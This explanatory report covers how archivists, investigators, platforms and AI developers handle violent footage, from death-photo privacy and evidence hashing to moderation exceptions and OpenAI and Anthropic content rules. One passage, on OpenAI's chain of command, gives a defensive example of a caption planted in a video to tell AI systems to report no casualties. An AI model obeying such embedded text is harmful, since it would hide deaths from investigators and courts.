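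The Los Angeles Times' *High Court Upholds Family Privacy in Death Photos* predicted that the *Favish* ruling would strengthen objections to releasing other images, including pictures of the remains of space shuttle crews. But relatives do not always agree on whether images should be released. In April 2025 the US government published Senator Robert Kennedy's autopsy photographs among thousands of pages of records. CTV News' *Robert Kennedy’s daughter laments ‘pain’ of autopsy photos* reports that President Trump had asked Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the senator's son and a member of Trump's cabinet, whether to include them. Kennedy Jr. called it an agonising choice but said the public interest outweighed the family's. His sister Kerry said she had not supported the release and described the pain of seeing their father's body.

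The 1966 deed handles such disagreements by giving one representative the decision, and the Florida law by ranking the relatives. Both methods require someone to know who the dead person is. Nobody has yet identified the two people in the market clip, so an archivist would have no relative to ask and would have to protect the interests of a family that may not know the video exists.

### Jihadology's login page

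Archives of extremist propaganda carry the further risk that some viewers will admire or imitate what they see. The researcher Aaron Zelin founded the website Jihadology to collect and analyse material from jihadist groups. By 2019 it had more than 13,000 articles and about 750 gigabytes of video. Researchers relied on it, but jihadists could also use it.

Jihadology's openness became a public controversy. Winter (2019), in *Researching Jihadist Propaganda*, points to a debate in late 2018 and early 2019, when the Financial Times linked extremist videos to tension between the UK and American technology companies, and the journalist Graeme Wood argued against shutting the archive down. In April 2019 the site moved its most sensitive material behind a login, as Tech Against Terrorism announced in *Launching an updated version of Jihadology to limit terrorist exploitation* (2019). Tech Against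 Terrorism, a UN-backed initiative that works with internet companies, did the technical work, and the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, founded by Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube, sponsored it.

The check is mostly automatic. According to Jihadology's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the site accepts registrations from email addresses that suggest a suitable institution, such as those ending in .edu, .gov or .mil, British-style academic addresses, and un.org. Anyone else can email the site to explain why they want access and wait for a decision. Unregistered visitors can read the analysis but see only the title and date of locked entries. Logged-in users get a warning before sensitive material, and the videos play on the site's own player. Only Jihadology administers the accounts, and it promised not to give registration data to governments, the companies' forum or Tech Against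 Terrorism.

An email domain is easy to check and lets a professor in within minutes, but it is weak evidence of purpose. Every first-year student at an American university may have a .edu address, and anyone can buy a .org address, which the site's explanation also gives as an example of an accepted ending. Meanwhile, a freelance journalist with years of experience has to apply in writing, with no guarantee of access. This manual route is essential to the system's fairness, but it depends on the people who run one small site having time to read the applications.

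How well a password restricts access is also uncertain. In BuzzFeed News' *Now Academics Studying ISIS Are Feeling the Heat of An Internet Crackdown*, Pieter Van Ostaeyen, who ran a similar site, said that jihadist accounts on Telegram had mentioned his site even after he put it behind a password. Those mentions don't prove that anyone got in. A login would at least stop casual visitors, but it can't stop an approved user from sharing a video.

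Zelin had reservations about the pressure on researchers. In *The Case of Jihadology and the Securitization of Academia*, Zelin (2021) uses the site's history to examine how governments and technology companies treat this kind of scholarship. In *Highly nuanced policy is very difficult to apply at scale*, Zelin (2023) found that up to 60% of the extremism researchers he surveyed had lost accounts or had material taken down. Researchers who had experienced a takedown had more reason to answer, so the share among all extremism researchers may be lower. The removals still explain why scholars value a restricted archive, where they can view videos that a platform might delete.

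Tech Against Terrorism also built the Terrorist Content Analytics Platform, which finds terrorist material online and alerts the companies hosting it. The organisation planned to give vetted academics access to the material as well. Because it both controls this access and helps companies remove the originals, it has considerable influence over what researchers can study. Official lists of terrorist groups largely determine what the platform collects. Governments have listed many more Islamist than far-right groups, so even vetted researchers would get an uneven picture of violent extremism.

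### Consent and anonymity in medicine

Pathologists need to share pictures to teach and to get second opinions, and medical rules allow much of this without asking the patient each time. In the UK, the General Medical Council, which regulates doctors, does not require separate consent to make certain images during care, including X-rays and pictures of internal organs or pathology slides. Doctors may reuse these for what the Council calls secondary purposes, such as teaching or research, once they have anonymised them, but they need the patient's consent for an identifiable picture. The Council also warns that seemingly insignificant details can identify someone, as the dead man's clothing could in the training exercise for editors.

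Under the privacy rule of HIPAA, the US federal health records law, a hospital can treat an image as anonymous after removing 18 kinds of identifier, such as names, most dates, record numbers and full-face photographs, as long as it does not know that what remains could identify the person. Even then, a tattoo or an unusual injury that was in the news can reveal who the person is.

The duty of confidentiality continues after the patient dies. HIPAA protects health information for 50 years after death, but it covers healthcare providers and insurers, and many coroners' offices are neither. State laws such as Florida's therefore matter more for forensic photographs. The UK's human tissue law requires consent for many uses of tissue from the dead but does not cover photographs, so the Human Tissue Authority refers professionals to the General Medical Council's guidance on images.

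Social media made these questions more pressing, because a picture that a pathologist posts for colleagues can reach the patient's relatives. In the AMA Journal of Ethics in 2016, Genevieve Crane and Jerad Gardner acknowledged that pictures of autopsies, whole organs and skin conditions were particularly contentious. They still thought the educational benefits far outweighed the harm if pathologists used common sense and followed ordinary privacy rules. Gardner defended sharing properly anonymised images again in 2019, with Timothy Allen.

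Anonymisation works better for a microscope slide than for a photograph of a body. Hardly anyone could recognise a relative from a slide of liver cells. But if a pathologist posts a photograph of a named victim's wound a day after a widely reported shooting, readers can work out the name from the date and place. Anonymisation also doesn't spare relatives the distress of recognising the picture themselves, which was central to the *Favish* ruling.

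### ChatGPT-4 and the gunshot wounds

Researchers at the University of Catania had to apply such rules when they tested a chatbot on forensic photographs. *From Description to Diagnostics* used three sets of images: 36 gunshot wounds from a medical website, 40 photographs of uninjured skin, and 40 photographs of wounds from 16 suicides and homicides handled by the university's forensic institute. Because the case photographs came from judicial files, Italian rules did not require written consent. An ethics committee approved the study, and the researchers cropped the pictures to hide each person's identity and sex and the part of the body shown.

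The researchers uploaded each wound photograph to the February 2024 version of ChatGPT-4 and asked for a description from a medico-legal point of view. For the skin photographs, they asked whether there was an injury. They then told the model what it had got right and wrong on the website images and skin photographs, and uploaded the same pictures again. They uploaded each case photograph only once.

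| Images | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website entrance wounds, before feedback | 10 | 5 | 13 | 46% |
| Website entrance wounds, after feedback | 15 | 8 | 5 | 18% |
| Website exit wounds, before feedback | 1 | 4 | 3 | 38% |
| Website exit wounds, after feedback | 0 | 4 | 4 | 50% |
| Uninjured skin, before feedback | 35 | 4 | 1 | 3% |
| Uninjured skin, after feedback | 38 | 0 | 2 | 5% |
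| Entrance wounds from real cases | 14 | 3 | 6 | 26% |
| Exit wounds from real cases | 1 | 8 | 8 | 47% |

In the study's abstract, the researchers claim a statistically significant improvement on entrance wounds after feedback, but in their results they found no significant difference. Any improvement would have been hard to interpret, because the model had just received the answers for those pictures. The researchers also give an accuracy of 68% for entrance wounds, but they counted 15 of 28 descriptions, or 54%, as fully correct. On real exit wounds, the model was fully correct once in 17 attempts.

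The study reports no refusals, but its scoring had no category for them, so a refusal could have been counted as a wrong answer. Close crops and a medico-legal question may also have made the requests look more clinical than a full photograph of a body would.

These error rates do not describe current models, and ChatGPT-4 was not the best software for the job even at the time. *The application of artificial intelligence in forensic pathology* (Orsini, Cioffi and colleagues, 2025) reviews systems trained specifically on wounds. One, by Cheng and colleagues, correctly classified about 88% of both entrance and exit wounds in its test images. The review's highest figure, 98%, is for a different, easier task, estimating shooting distance from photographs of piglet carcasses.

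The Catania researchers think missing context probably contributed to ChatGPT-4's mistakes. A pathologist normally knows where on the body the wound is and often knows something about the weapon and the distance, but the team left all of this out, partly to protect the dead. Including it might have produced better answers, but it would also have given a technology company more information about 16 people who had died violently.

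## How do human rights investigators handle violent footage, and what protects those who watch it?

Investigators who want to prove that the market strike was a crime have to find the clip, save it, watch parts of it many times and, perhaps years later, explain to a court exactly what they did. Their professional rules therefore protect the evidence, the people in the footage and, increasingly, the investigators themselves.

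Much of this work relies on open sources, meaning material that anyone can get from the internet, such as a video on social media. The UN human rights office (OHCHR) and the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote a guide to it, the *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2020; final UN edition 2022). The Protocol sets out principles and methods that should still apply when software changes, and does not recommend particular software.

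### The market clip under the Berkeley Protocol

Before searching for the video, investigators consider who might try to trace or attack them, including the army that carried out the strike. They also work out who in the area posts online and who doesn't. A woman who shares a phone with male relatives may not post about sexual violence, and such violence often happens where nobody is filming. Investigators could therefore find many videos of air strikes and none of rape even if rape was common. They also write down who may open, share and delete what they collect, and how the team will look after its members.

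Before saving the clip, an investigator should check that it is relevant to the case, plausible at first sight and safe to download. The team must also be able to meet any legal duties that come with holding it. Data minimisation, the principle of collecting no more than the case needs, is a reason not to download everything the uploader ever posted. But platforms often delete graphic videos, so the investigator should immediately save the most reliable copy available and look for a better one later.

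For material that may go to court, the Protocol calls for at least the web address, the page's source code and a dated capture of the full page. A good record also includes the video file, its metadata (such as the upload time and any location tag), relevant comments, the name of the person who collected it, and any false online identity that person used. The investigator also records a hash.

A hash is a short string of characters that a program computes from the entire contents of a file. The common SHA-256 method produces a string of 64 characters, whatever the file's size. The same file always produces the same hash, but changing even one pixel produces a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with matching SHA-256 hashes. If an investigator records a video's hash and a court's expert computes the same one five years later, the file has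 not changed in between. A matching hash doesn't prove that the video was genuine in the first place, because a fake has a hash too. It also doesn't help an archivist find other copies of the clip, because a platform that compresses a video changes its hash even if viewers can't see any difference.

The investigator then stores the file untouched as the evidentiary copy and makes working copies for all other uses, ideally kept on a separate system. A custody record lists everyone who has held the file, when they had it and what they did with it. The Protocol cites IT experts' advice to keep at least three copies on two types of storage, with one copy in a different place. Staff can periodically recompute the hashes of a random sample of files to find any that have become corrupted.

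Verification covers the source, the file and the content. An investigator checks whether the uploader's other posts suggest that the uploader was in the country, and examines any metadata the platform has not removed. Shop signs may help identify the location, buildings may match a satellite image, and the length of the shadows can indicate the time of day. The earliest copy online may have passed through private messages first, so investigators should describe it only as the first copy they found. They should also be careful about identifying people by their faces, which usually requires a forensic expert, because untrained people can make errors that put a stranger under suspicion.

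During analysis, the team places the clip on a map and timeline with other incidents, and may ask specialists about the weapon or the wounds. Its report should describe gaps in the evidence and include anything that points towards innocence. The team should also document any use of an algorithm to process the footage and consider how the algorithm might be biased.

Publishing the method can endanger the person who filmed. In *Ethical Considerations for Open-Source Investigations into International Crimes*, Koenig (2024), a coordinator of the Protocol, describes an organisation that posts the coordinates of where someone stood while filming. Readers can then check the finding, but anyone who wants to punish that person can use the coordinates too. She proposes that when neither the law nor a professional code settles such a question, investigators should weigh the options against the values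 of safety, accuracy and dignity. For the market clip, they could give the exact coordinates to a court and only the name of the district to the public.

### Why keep an original that few people should open?

A copy blurred for a news audience makes poor evidence because it hides the wounds. Cropping could remove a rifle lying next to a body, which a defence lawyer would want to know about. The edited file would also have a different hash from the one on record. If the investigator had thrown away the original, nobody could establish what the editing had removed.

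But investigators can preserve a file without watching it, because a computer can copy it, move it and recompute its hash without playing it. The team could allow only one or two people to open the evidentiary copy, and give everyone else just the part of a working copy that their task requires. A translator would get the sound, the person working out the location the seconds that show shop signs, and the pathologist the frames that show injuries. The Protocol calls for organisations to have a clear policy on who can see which data, and database settings that enforce it.

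Restricting access this way also leaves fewer people who could leak the clip or accidentally alter it. But people who see only fragments can misunderstand them. A translator who has only the audio may hear someone shout a warning about a gun but can't tell whether the gun is in the picture. At least one person has to watch the whole clip with its sound, and a second person probably should too if the finding depends on the first person's interpretation.

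### Footage of sexual violence and of children

Someone studying the market strike might also come across a video of soldiers assaulting a prisoner. Investigators may encounter such footage without looking for it, according to the Institute for International Criminal Investigations' *Release of the Open-Source Practitioner’s Guide to the Murad Code* (2025). The Murad Code, named after the Yazidi activist and survivor Nadia Murad, sets minimum standards for gathering and using information about systematic and conflict-related sexual violence. In December 2025, the Institute and UC Berkeley's Human Rights Center released a companion for people who work with online material, the *Open-Source Practitioner’s Guide to the Murad Code*. It covers preparation, investigation and verification, and reporting, and deals with consent, data minimisation and child sexual abuse material.

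The Centre for Information Resilience (CIR), which conducts open-source investigations into conflicts and human rights abuses, commented on a draft of the guide and has been changing its own rules to match. Under the rules it describes in *A milestone in standards for CRSV investigations*, staff have to explain what an investigation would add and whether another organisation is better placed to do it. Only trained, senior or specialist investigators should handle the material, and they should see no more of it than they need. CIR keeps the material in restricted storage and almost never publishes it. It does not ask survivors for testimony or accept their medical files.

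The case for such strict limits is that a survivor may not know the video exists and may never have agreed to anyone keeping it. Each additional viewing or copy increases the chance that a relative or the attacker will identify the survivor. Koenig's rule that investigators should never share videos of sexual violence unnecessarily protects the survivor's dignity and spares colleagues from seeing the footage.

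CIR has found that footage of the violence itself is rare. CIR can often contribute more by monitoring a place that survivors have already identified, such as a detention centre. Satellite images and social media posts may show which military unit was there and who commanded it, which helps connect the commander to the crime without anyone having to view an assault.

Investigators who possess child sexual abuse material may be prosecuted even if their intentions are good. M3AAWG (2021), an industry group that fights online abuse, notes that possessing even one such image is illegal in almost every country. CIR's "Do Not Touch" protocol covers this potentially illegal content and includes a process for reporting the website to the authorities. The protocol overrides the usual instinct to save evidence before it disappears. An automated collection tool could easily break the rule by downloading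 an illegal image and copying it to three drives before anyone knew what it was.

Some authorities define illegal child abuse material to include more than sexual material. The Victorian Government's *Receiving serious violent or child sexual abuse material* (2026), a procedure for child protection staff in the Australian state, also includes depictions of children suffering serious violence. It isn't clear that this would cover a child wounded in an air strike, but an investigator in Victoria should get legal advice before assuming the market clip is safe to keep.

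### What repeated viewing does to people

Secondary trauma can affect people who have never been near the violence. In *Let's talk about mental health*, an introduction to CIR's internal guidelines, Winny describes intrusive thoughts at night, guilt about other people's misery, and a feeling of distance from colleagues and family. The reaction may follow one particular video or build up over months. It can also weaken an investigation, because a distressed person may become careless about security, as the Berkeley Protocol warns.

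In 2014 Anthony Feinstein, Blair Audet and Elizabeth Waknine published a study of newsroom journalists who worked with violent images supplied by the public. Sarridis, Papadopoulou and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Viewer Impact from Disturbing Imagery using AI Filters*, cite it as evidence that the risk of secondary trauma rises with how often or how long people view such images. This is consistent with the footage causing the harm, but people who see the most violence may also work longer hours or cover worse events, and studies of people in their ordinary jobs can't fully separate these causes.

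Research on content moderators, who check whether posts break a platform's rules, has found a similar pattern. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Gergle and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey of 188 moderators in which those who saw distressing content more often had more lasting distress. Other studies have found nightmares, depression, anxiety and substance use disorders among moderators. Many moderators screen thousands of graphic items a day under confidentiality agreements and never learn whether their work helped anyone. Investigators usually watch fewer videos and have a clearer purpose, so the moderators' rates of illness may not apply to them. But they may have to replay the same death twenty times to establish where a shot came from.

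People also differ in how they react to graphic images. Among the 107 people in Sarridis and colleagues' study, most of them journalists and human rights investigators, 36% said they rarely reacted badly, 39% said they sometimes did, and 17% said they often or almost always did. The participants were still in or close to such jobs, so the figures may leave out the people whom the work affected most.

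### Tags, silence and smaller screens

Baker, Stover and colleagues (2020), in *Safer Viewing*, looked specifically at ways to reduce secondary trauma in open-source investigations. Two of its authors, Eric Stover and Alexa Koenig, also coordinated the Berkeley Protocol, which lists practical measures for the same purpose:

- turning off the sound on a first viewing, or whenever the task doesn't need it, because sound carries much of the emotion
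- making the video window smaller
- covering the graphic part of the picture while studying something else in it
- warning colleagues before sending them graphic material
- working in pairs, taking regular breaks and avoiding late nights

Koenig adds that people should not watch such material in bed. Most of these steps are free and could plausibly help, but the Protocol gives no measure of how much each one helps. Some also conflict with the work. The market clip's soundtrack might contain a second explosion or aircraft noise, so someone eventually has to listen to it.

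CIR gives each dataset red, amber and green labels for graphic content, and adds tags so that investigators know what type of content they might encounter before they open it. In the market investigation, the segment with the wounded child would presumably be red and the one that shows only shop signs green. CIR has also turned off automatic previews on its collaboration platforms, so that a picture of a body doesn't appear in an unrelated conversation.

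Winny doesn't report a test of the labels. The experiments on audience warnings give little reason to expect a red label to make the video less upsetting. The label may be more useful for deciding who watches. When people know what a segment contains before playing it, a manager can give the red segments to someone who has had a quiet week, and an investigator with a child the same age as the one in the clip can ask a colleague to take that segment.

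Support from colleagues also matters. The Protocol recommends regular debriefings, partly so that investigators can see what their work achieves, and CIR is trialling training for managers in how to lead them. Sarridis and colleagues cite interviews with moderators who had viewed child sexual abuse material, which found that social support and recognition of their role were important. Those moderators preferred specialist therapy to be mandatory. One advantage of this is that people can get help without admitting to a manager that they are struggling.

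### Blurs, greyscale and drawings

Another approach is to alter the image. Two earlier studies tested this for content moderation: Sowmya Karunakaran and Rashmi Ramakrishan examined greyscale and blurring in 2019, and Anubrata Das, Brandon Dang and Matthew Lease examined blurring in 2020. The title of the 2020 paper describes interactive blurring as "fast, accurate, and healthier". Sarridis and colleagues, however, point out that blurring often hides what a moderator needs to understand the image, and that the research on greyscale and blurring raised concerns about obscured content and eye strain. Hidden detail would be a bigger problem for investigators, who might need to read the badge on a corpse's sleeve, while a moderator may only need to recognise that the post shows a corpse.

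Sarridis and colleagues wanted a filter that would remove less information. They compared two conventional filters, one that blurred the whole picture and one that blurred only the disturbing part, with an AI model that redrew photographs as black-and-white drawings, lightly coloured drawings or Renaissance paintings. Of the 107 participants, 86 responded to personal invitations and 21 to an open call. More than half encountered potentially disturbing content from the public at least several times a week.

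In the first part, participants saw one picture through each filter, described what it showed, and rated seven feelings, including distress and fear, from 1 to 5. They rated the original pictures in the same way. In the second part, they saw four other pictures through all five filters and rated how disturbing each version was. The researchers also asked how much they would use each filter at work.

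| Filter | Could interpret the picture | Fall in negative feelings from original | How disturbing, second part (1–5) | Would use at work (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full blur | 7% | 26% | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Partial blur | 96% | 26% | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Painting | 81% | 38% | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| Coloured drawing | 82% | 18% | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| Black-and-white drawing | 97% | 30% | 2.0 | 3.0 |

The percentages in the first part are a poor basis for ranking the filters, because each filter was tested on a different picture. The picture used for the coloured drawing scored only 1.6 for negative feelings before filtering, so the filter had little distress to remove. The second part is a fairer comparison because all the filters were tested on the same four pictures. In that part, the black-and-white drawing was clearly the least disturbing.

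The 97% figure for the drawing includes a successful description of a dead man on the floor in front of two people, one of them in flip-flops. That is enough to decide whether a picture is worth investigating, but not to establish whether the man died from a bullet or an explosion. People who interpreted the partly blurred picture relied mainly on the area outside the blur, so the 96% figure for that picture doesn't mean they could see the injury.

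The participants seem to have understood this. They were most willing to use the partial blur, even though it was the most disturbing filter in the second part, presumably because it leaves the rest of the photograph intact. One wrote, "I will always eventually have to look at the original." Several suggested looking at a filtered version first to prepare themselves, and others wanted filters for viewings after they had seen the original. Some thought that much of the benefit came from removing colour, particularly red. If so, a greyscale setting might provide part of it without an AI model redrawing anything. But one participant found that some filters made things worse, because they left the viewer to imagine what was missing.

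The study measured how people felt while answering a questionnaire, so it couldn't show whether a filter prevents nightmares after six months of work, or whether seeing a drawing first makes the original easier to bear. The experiments with audience warnings found no sign that people brace themselves when warned, though a filtered picture gives them much more information than a warning. A better test would assign some investigators to work with filters for several months and compare their symptoms and mistakes with those of colleagues who work without filters.

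### Letting software look first

AI could reduce exposure by identifying which footage people need to watch. For the market investigation, the software would work only on copies. Like the software used for the Bangladesh archive, it would transcribe and describe each 30-second segment and group duplicate videos, so that the team doesn't have to watch the same deaths on five platforms. If the bodies and the child appear in only two of the six segments, anyone on the team can watch the other four.

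An investigator who needs the street name could use the model's descriptions to find the segment with the sign without opening the others. Descriptions should stay brief because detailed ones can themselves cause anxiety. For the two violent segments, a second model could turn the frames into drawings or cover the wounds, with a button that reveals the original to people with permission. Sarridis and colleagues propose a similar combination, in which one model finds potentially disturbing images and another applies the filter. In *Digital Investigations of Systematic and Conflict Related-Sexual Violence*, Koenig (2025) also considers how machine learning might help investigate those crimes.

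If the model fails to recognise a body, someone sees it without warning, which is unpleasant but no worse than what happens now. If it covers too much, an investigator loses time uncovering harmless frames. Labelling a segment irrelevant when it contains evidence is more serious, because then nobody may ever watch it. A missed rifle could lead the team to describe a fighter as a civilian, and a missed white flag could hide a crime. The AI drawing has a similar weakness, since it replaces the photograph's details with the model's version of them. It can help someone decide whether to open the original, but it isn't reliable enough to identify a uniform.

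The model may also miss some crimes more often than others. A system that looks for blood and explosions could ignore a quiet video of guards leading women into a building. Just Security, a law and policy publication, warns that digital investigators may already overlook sexual violence, partly because people refer to it online in subtle or coded ways. A model that learns from earlier investigators' choices could overlook it too, across the whole archive.

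One safeguard is to have people watch a random sample of what the model rejected. Suppose it rejects 10,000 segments, and reviewers watch 300 of them without finding anything relevant. If 1% of the rejected segments were relevant, the chance of finding none would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The team could be fairly confident that the true share is below 1%, but the model could still have missed almost 100 relevant segments. A researcher counting air strikes could probably accept that, but a defence lawyer looking for the one video that clears a client could not, and would need to be able to search the rejected material.

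Someone also has to watch the sample and the material that developers use to build and test the filter. Pendse and colleagues describe nightmares, intrusive thoughts and symptoms of post-traumatic stress among red-teamers, the people who test AI models by trying to make them produce harmful content. Their work differs from labelling war footage, but an organisation that buys an AI filter should ask who viewed disturbing images during its development and what support they had.

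## What exceptions do platforms and AI developers make for violent images?

Investigators hurry to save videos like the market clip because the platform may soon delete them. Platforms ban much violent footage but make exceptions based on context, and their software was sorting huge numbers of uploads under those rules years before chatbots could describe video. AI developers have since written similar exceptions, though they face a different decision. YouTube has to decide whether the public may see an existing video, while OpenAI has to decide whether a model may describe that video to one person or make a new one.

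### Shock, context and age limits on YouTube

YouTube's *Violent or graphic content policies* ban violent or gory content intended to shock or disgust viewers, and content that encourages violence. The uploader's intention therefore matters for most footage of corpses, torture or the aftermath of an attack. The ban on footage of corpses with massive injuries, such as severed limbs, applies regardless of intention.

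YouTube may allow material it normally bans if it has an educational, documentary, scientific or artistic context, or if showing it is in the public interest. It can also limit a video to signed-in adults instead of removing it. For example, YouTube might remove a video of people injured in a road accident, but only age-restrict a news report that shows the same footage and explains what happened.

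YouTube infers an uploader's intention from signs such as how long the violence lasts, whether it is the focus of the video, whether the uploader blurred it, and what the title and tags suggest. For example, YouTube says it will remove phone footage of a fatal accident titled "Crazy accident".

The policy is less clear about where the context has to appear. For educational content in general, YouTube requires it in the video's images or audio and does not accept a title or description instead. But for footage of war zones, civil unrest, humanitarian crises and natural disasters, it also accepts context in the title or description.

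This could decide what happens to the market clip, which has no narration. The video has a reasonable claim to the exception if the bystander gives the place and date in the title and writes that a strike has killed civilians, but probably not if the title is "Warning: lots of blood". Someone who has just survived a strike may not write a title, which leaves YouTube with very little context for judging the video.

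YouTube may refuse to host videos of violent sexual assault, whatever their context. The same applies to videos that a perpetrator filmed during a deadly attack if weapons, violence or injured victims can be seen or heard. These rules protect survivors and deny killers an audience, but they can also remove some of the best evidence, because soldiers who film their own crimes may record their faces, their unit and the orders they received. The International Criminal Court's 2017 arrest warrant for the Libyan commander Mahmoud al-Werfalli was based partly on videos of killings that had circulated on social media.

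Even the milder measures can hinder investigators. Age-restricted videos require signing in, which blocks researchers who avoid using accounts for security reasons and collection tools that don't log in. Penalties also build up. YouTube usually gives a warning for a first violation, but it may close a channel and remove all its videos after three strikes within 90 days. Someone who documents a war every day faces a much higher risk of this than someone who posts one clip.

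### Removal or a warning screen on Facebook and Instagram

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, sorts violent images mainly by how graphic they are. It removes the most graphic, such as videos of dismemberment outside a medical setting, and puts a warning screen over many others. It can also make what it calls a newsworthiness allowance, leaving up a post that breaks its rules if it decides that the public interest outweighs the harm.

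A warning screen is a weak barrier, since most people in the Instagram experiments uncovered the images. But it keeps the video online for anyone who needs it, including relatives looking for a missing person and investigators who haven't found it yet. For the market clip, the choice between a screen and removal matters much more than the wording of the warning.

### What happened to footage of real wars

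Human Rights Watch cites social media posts as evidence in its reports, so the disappearance of violent footage affects its work. In *Video Unavailable* (2020), it checked 5,396 posts, videos and images it had cited since 2007 and found that 619, or 11%, were gone.

This figure doesn't measure how often the exceptions failed, since some of those posts may have broken the rules. It probably also understates how much evidence disappears, because Human Rights Watch could only cite videos that stayed online long enough for a researcher to find them. The count would leave out any video that software blocked during upload.

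The BBC examined that earlier stage in *AI: War crimes evidence erased by social media platforms* (2023). Its journalists used new accounts to try to post four videos of attacks on civilians in Ukraine. Instagram removed three of them within a minute. YouTube first age-restricted the same three, roughly as its written policy would suggest, but removed them ten minutes later. The BBC unsuccessfully appealed on the ground that the videos contained evidence of war crimes.

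Four videos are too few to estimate an error rate, and a new account may look suspicious to a moderation system because it has no history. But a bystander who has never posted about war is in much the same position. The BBC journalists' experience suggests that a written exception does little to help such a person if software removes their footage and their appeal fails.

Meta's Oversight Board, which Meta funds but does not control, has reviewed some of these mistakes. In December 2023 it ruled on an Instagram video of the aftermath of a strike at or near Al-Shifa Hospital in Gaza City. Like the market clip, the video showed casualties, including children. Meta's automated systems had removed it and then rejected the user's appeal. After the Hamas attack of 7 October, Meta had temporarily lowered the confidence threshold for automatically removing posts, which made such mistakes more likely.

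Meta restored the video behind a warning screen once the Board took up the case. The Board agreed with using the screen but objected that Meta had also stopped recommending the video. A video that the platform doesn't recommend reaches fewer people, and the person who posted it may not know why.

The Board went further in a November 2024 decision about the attack on Crocus City Hall, a concert venue near Moscow. Meta's rules banned footage of the moment when such an attack hits visible victims, even if people shared it to report or condemn the attack. The Board accepted that three Facebook posts had broken this rule, but told Meta to restore them with warning screens because of their value to the public. It also recommended a general exception for news reporting, condemnation and raising awareness, as long as viewers could not identify the victims.

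The Board reasons much like a newspaper editor, who would also ask what the pictures add and whether a family could recognise the dead. But Meta has to make decisions on a far larger scale. The editors who discussed the photograph of the drowned father and daughter spent a long time on one picture, while the Board reviews only a tiny fraction of Meta's decisions. Software makes most of the rest, often from a file with no caption.

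An AI model has one advantage over that software: it can ask a user what the footage is for. The developer's rules determine whether it should need to ask.

### OpenAI's three classes of content

OpenAI's Model Spec sorts sensitive material into classes that carry different restrictions. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the February 2025 version, summarises them:

- **Prohibited content** covers only sexual content involving minors. The model must not generate it, or transform it if a user supplies it.
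- **Restricted content** includes dangerous information and sensitive personal data. The model should not generate it, but may transform what the user supplies.
- **Sensitive content** includes erotica and gore. The model may generate it in appropriate contexts, and may transform what the user supplies.

The October 2025 version requires a context such as news or science for extreme gore, so a picture of covered bodies beside a damaged stall may not need an exception.

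The market clip can involve more than one class of content. The wounds are sensitive content, but a bystander's private details would be restricted content. A model following these rules could therefore describe an injury in detail but decline to find out where the injured person lives. The investigator may find it harder to get the address than the description, although the injury is the more disturbing subject.

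The rule on supplied material also requires less of the user than the exception for gore, which allows a new gory image only in a suitable context. A user can get an existing video translated or described without being a journalist or explaining the purpose. This is more generous than an archive that asks every reader for a reason, and it helps people without professional credentials, such as a man trying to learn whether his brother is in the clip.

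This rule fits requests less well when they would reveal more than the user already had, such as matching faces across clips. OpenAI's condition that the model add no new disallowed content has to cover those requests, and it is easier to apply because OpenAI classifies personal data as restricted content.

### Who can change OpenAI's rules?

Newsrooms may use these models through another company's software, so it matters which instructions take priority. OpenAI ranks them in what it calls a chain of command. Root rules come first, and nobody can override them in a conversation. System rules, which only OpenAI can set, come next, followed by the application developer's instructions, the user's instructions, and guidelines that the model may set aside when the context suggests it should.

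In the February 2025 version, neither developers nor users could cancel the content rules. A newspaper that built its own tool on an OpenAI model could not switch off the rule on gore, but it could provide the kind of context the exception requires by telling the model that the tool was for editors reviewing news footage. The same statement would also work for someone who was not an editor, which is one argument for checking who the users are.

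Developers can also be stricter than OpenAI. A company that makes a homework app might tell the model to avoid all violent material. The app would then refuse to describe a photograph of a massacre for a history student, even though the Model Spec does not require it to refuse. To the student, this would look the same as a refusal under OpenAI's own rules.

The chain of command also helps people who work with footage from hostile sources, because text inside an image or video has no authority over the model unless a higher instruction grants it. If someone who wanted to hide the strike added a caption telling AI systems to report no casualties, the model should treat the caption as part of the evidence and still mention the bodies.

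### The October 2026 rewrite

In December 2025, OpenAI replaced the October 2025 text with a version that added principles for users under 18. It published another revision in October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (29 October 2026), OpenAI says it has reorganised the document around five values, including minimising harm and being faithful to what people intend. A new subsection covers how the model should use conversations, memories and other evidence to understand what a person wants, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

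This could help an archivist whose earlier conversations are all about cataloguing, because the model would have more context than a single gruesome upload. It could also make the model's behaviour less consistent, since a freelance investigator with a new account might get a more cautious answer to the same question.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the previous one and judged them similar in philosophy and practice. That makes a reversal on gore unlikely, but individual rules may still have changed, so a newsroom that depends on the 2025 exception should check it against the new text. Mowshowitz also complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases, which are common with disturbing footage. For example, a request to show what a rifle bullet does to a child's body might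 come from a reporter with the Washington Post's reasons for publishing or from someone who enjoys such pictures, and either might claim that it is for news.

### How Anthropic's ban on gore changed

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used to have a much broader written ban. Its *Usage Policy* (2024) took effect on 6 June 2024, and the current version, *Usage Policy* (2026), took effect on 12 November 2026. Several differences between the two versions affect people who work with disturbing footage.

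| Subject | From 6 June 2024 | From 12 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Real violence | No violent or gory content inspired by real acts of violence | No separate rule |
| Graphic violence and gore | No promoting, trivialising or depicting graphic violence or gratuitous gore | No promoting, trivialising or glorifying either |
| Sexual violence | No content depicting it | No promoting, trivialising or glorifying it |
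| Child abuse | No facilitating or depicting it | No facilitating it |
| Journalism published automatically | High-risk, so a professional must review it and readers must know about the AI | Not on the high-risk list |

The important change is the removal of the word "depict". Read literally, the 2024 policy did not let a journalist ask Claude for an accurate account of the bodies in the market clip, because the account would have depicted graphic violence from a real event. The phrase "inspired by" suggests that Anthropic may have meant only invented gore. But the gore rules had no exception for news or history, so a journalist had to hope that Claude and Anthropic would apply them sensibly.

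The 2026 wording is about the attitude the content expresses. A neutral description of a dead man's injuries does not promote, trivialise or glorify anything, so Claude would not need to know whether the user was a reporter. A request to make the same description funny would break the rule even if a reporter made it. YouTube similarly considers whether a video is meant to shock or disgust.

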